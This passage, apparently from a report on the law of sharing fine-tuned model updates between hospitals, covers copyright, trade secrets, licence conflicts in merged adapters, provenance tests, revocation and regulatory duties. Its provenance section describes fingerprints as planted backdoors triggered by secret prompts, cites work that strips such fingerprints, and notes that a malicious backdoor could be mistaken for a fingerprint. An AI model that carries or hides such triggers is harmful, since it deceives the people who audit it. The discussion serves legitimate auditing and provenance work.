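Copyright generally protects a person's creative choices, so it may not cover the first hospital's update. The hospital's staff chose the reports and the training settings, but the training program calculated the numbers. American law requires a human author, and EU law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. British law treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, though the government has consulted on abolishing this rule. The training program and its documentation are easier to protect, because people wrote them.

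The EU also has a database right, which protects investment in collecting existing data. In a 2004 case about lists of horse races, the Court of Justice held that the right does not cover investment in creating the data. Because training creates the weights, the ruling suggests that the right does not protect them. No court appears to have decided whether anyone can own copyright in a set of weights.

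Trade secrecy suits an update better than copyright because it doesn't require an author. Under both the EU's 2016 directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the information must be secret and valuable because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A hospital that sends its update to one partner under a confidentiality agreement can meet these conditions. It would lose the protection if it posted the file publicly on Hugging Face.

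Trade secrecy would not stop someone from training a similar update independently. Under the EU directive, a person who lawfully holds a product may study and test it to find out how it works, unless a contract forbids this. The first hospital would therefore want a clause against extracting its training data. The clause needs careful drafting, because a recipient checking for patients' names might run the same program as one trying to steal them. The agreement could allow the tests but limit who sees the results and what they may do with them.

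A contract can also settle ownership between its parties. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, anyone who modifies the model owns the modification as far as Meta is concerned. But a contract does not bind anyone outside it. If the second hospital passed the update to a software company, the first hospital could sue the second for breach of contract. To stop the company from using the update, the first hospital would generally have to show that the company knew, or should have known, that it had received someone else's secret.

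### How licences pass through an update

An update can carry obligations from the base model, the training data and every other update merged with it. The sender of an adapter for Llama 3.1 has to pass on Meta's licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". Meta's list of prohibited uses still applies. Google's terms for Gemma 3 also cover other models trained on Gemma's output to perform like it. A hospital that trained a different model on synthetic radiology reports written by Gemma might therefore have to consider those terms.

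A sender cannot give away rights in the training data that it never had, and buying the data through a contractor does not supply those rights. In September 2026 a US federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had built a rival to the legal database Westlaw. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* explains that ROSS paid another company to write about 25,000 memoranda for training, with questions based on thousands of Westlaw's copyrighted case summaries. The court held that this was not fair use, largely because ROSS was making a competing product. It left broader questions about generative AI open, but the ruling is relevant to any recipient that competes with the owner of the data.

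Incompatible terms cause the most trouble in a merger. Suppose the second hospital holds two adapters for the same base model, one for chest scans and one for bone scans, and averages them:

θ = θ₀ + ½Δ_chest + ½Δ_bone

It now wants to give the merged model to a company that will sell access to it. We assume for now that copyright protects all three components.

| Component | Licence | What it means for the merged model |
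|---|---|---|
| Base model | Apache 2.0 | Anyone may use it, if the notices stay with it |
| Chest adapter | Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike | Whoever shares it must let others use all of it commercially |
| Bone adapter | Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial | Nobody may use it commercially |

No licence can satisfy the last two rows. Changing the coefficients to 0.9 and 0.1 does not help, because the result is still an adaptation of both adapters. The hospital may use the merged model internally, because the share-alike condition applies only when it shares the result. However, it would have to be sure that its use was non-commercial. It could also publish the adapters as two separate files, each under its own licence. To let the company sell access to the merged model, the hospital would also need permission from the owner of the bone adapter.

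If the base model were Llama, the chest adapter would cause a problem even by itself, because the share-alike licence does not let the hospital add restrictions and Meta's licence requires the hospital to pass some on.

Creative Commons licences apply only where someone would otherwise need permission under copyright or a similar right. If nobody owns such a right in weights, the licence conditions may have no effect on an adapter. A signed contract avoids this doubt, because a promise not to sell the merged model is binding whether or not anyone owns the weights.

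### Proving that an update is inside another model

Suppose the first hospital suspects that a company has merged its update into a commercial model. If it can get the company's weights, it can subtract the base model and compare the remainder, D, with its own update:

cos = (D · Δ) / (‖D‖ ‖Δ‖)

If the company averaged ten updates of equal size, all at right angles to one another, the cosine between any one of them and the average would be 1/√10, or about 0.32. Two unrelated random lists of 16.8 million numbers would typically score about 0.0002. Comparing these scores could overstate the evidence that the company used the first hospital's update, because two hospitals that separately teach the same base model radiology may move its weights in similar directions. To find out what similarity is normal, the first hospital would need to compare its update with radiology updates that it knows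 others made independently.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a more rigorous test of whether two models are related. It calculates how likely the models would be to resemble each other so closely if they had started from separate random weights. Among 210 pairs of open models, the test correctly identified every related pair. But it would not settle the hospital's case. The hospital has to prove that the company used the update, and the company could truthfully reply that the models are related because both parties started from the same public base model.

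If the company offers only a chat service, the first hospital can't compare weights and has to look for evidence in the answers. It can plant a fingerprint before sending the update by training the model to give particular strange answers to secret prompts. vTune works in much the same way with one shared signature, but if the hospital instead chooses a separate random answer for each prompt, each matching answer adds evidence.

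Suppose a fingerprint consists of 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right answer to each. Even if merging erased all but five of the answers, such a model would have about a 15 in a trillion chance of getting at least five right. A fingerprint can therefore lose most of its answers and still be convincing, provided the hospital recorded the prompts and answers beforehand, for example by depositing a hash of them with a notary.

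Whether even five survive depends on the coefficient and on what else the company merged. In *MergePrint*, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) simulate a merged model during training and optimise the fingerprint to work there as well. They report that the owner can still detect it after the model is actually merged. Their method assumes that the person merging the models isn't trying to remove a fingerprint. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) deliberately attacked fingerprints and defeated ten recent schemes completely while keeping the models useful. A missing fingerprint therefore does not show that the company is innocent.

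Fingerprints also make the recipient's audit harder. A set of secret prompts that trigger unusual responses is a backdoor, so a backdoor detector may flag it. The second hospital may reject a legitimate update if the first doesn't disclose the fingerprint, but if it does, the second may mistake a malicious backdoor for the fingerprint and ignore it. A third party could hold the prompts and check whether any backdoor the second hospital finds matches them.

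Another test does not require the owner to plant anything in the model. Language models tend to memorise examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) checks whether a suspect model's predictions follow the order in which the owner shuffled its training data. An independent model would match a random order only by chance, so the probability of a false accusation is easy to calculate. The paper tests more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability of such a close match with an unrelated model was on the order of one in 100 million or less.

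Those tests used the order of the base models' original training data, which is much larger than a hospital's collection of reports. The first hospital would have to detect the order of perhaps 10,000 examples after averaging had weakened their influence.

### Taking permission back

An agreement can require the second hospital to stop using the update on a given date. If the hospital kept the adapter as a separate file, or as a removable expert like those in FlexOlmo, it can delete it. If it merged the update by simple addition and made no other changes, it can subtract λΔ, as long as it kept the update and recorded the coefficient λ. Rounding may leave small differences from the original weights.

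A bigger problem is that subtracting an update probably won't fully undo its effects after further training. For example, adding the update might raise one of the hospital's model weights from 0.310 to 0.311, and later training on the hospital's own reports might raise it to 0.314. Subtracting 0.001 gives 0.313, but without the update the later training would probably have moved the weight by a different amount, because the update affected the model's errors and those errors determined every later step. Some merging methods also discard small changes or entries on which the updates disagree, so subtracting the original update would remove changes that the merged model never received.

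The only certain remedy is to go back to a version from before the merger and repeat all the later work. This is expensive and does not affect copies the hospital has already given to others. Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The Munich judgment could indirectly lead to a similar result. OpenAI must stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' summary of the order, but nobody knows how to delete one song from a set of weights with certainty.

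A sender that expects to withdraw its permission should therefore forbid merging, or at least require the recipient to keep the unmerged files and log everything it does to the model after merging.

### Duties under public law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and someone who modifies such a model can become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is among the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding one.

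A radiology update would fall far below this threshold. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. If the first hospital fine-tunes the model on 10,000 reports of 500 tokens each, with three passes over the reports, it uses about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly 1/330,000 of the threshold. The second hospital uses almost no computing when it adds the finished update to its copy.

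A modifier that crosses the threshold must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. For a model without systemic risk, these duties cover only the modification. The threshold has little to do with what an update might do, since training on a few hundred examples can plant a backdoor.

Staying below the computing threshold does not exempt the hospitals from the Act's rules on finished systems. If the second hospital builds the updated model into a tool that helps diagnose patients, the tool may count as high-risk, and its provider then has separate duties. The hospital could become that provider by substantially modifying an existing high-risk tool or by putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, regardless of how much computing the update took.

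Export controls apply to updates mainly because of the knowledge they carry. Laws in the US, the EU and the UK restrict the transfer of technology needed to make listed goods, such as missile parts, and sending a file abroad can count as a transfer. In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce issued a rule to control weights themselves, covering unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, it announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

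An update trained on controlled engineering drawings could need an export licence if the model can reveal what was in them, though it is not settled how export control laws apply to weights. The sender can check its training data against the control lists. The recipient can't tell from the weights whether the training data was controlled, so it should ask for the sender's classification in writing, especially if it plans to send the model on to another country.

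Competitors also have to consider competition law. Article 101 of the EU treaty restricts agreements between companies that reduce competition, and a single exchange of commercially sensitive information can breach it. An EU regulation from 2023 exempts many joint research agreements if the competitors' combined market share is no more than 25% and every party has full access to the final results. American courts weigh the benefits of joint research against the harm to competition, and a venture that notifies the authorities faces lower damages if it loses in court.

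Drug companies that train a shared model of protein structures are exchanging technical knowledge, which is less sensitive than their prices or sales plans. But an update could reveal which diseases a company is working on, and a rival might change its research plans in response. Secure aggregation would reduce this risk but rule out audits of individual updates. The companies could instead have an independent auditor examine each update and tell the members only whether it passed.
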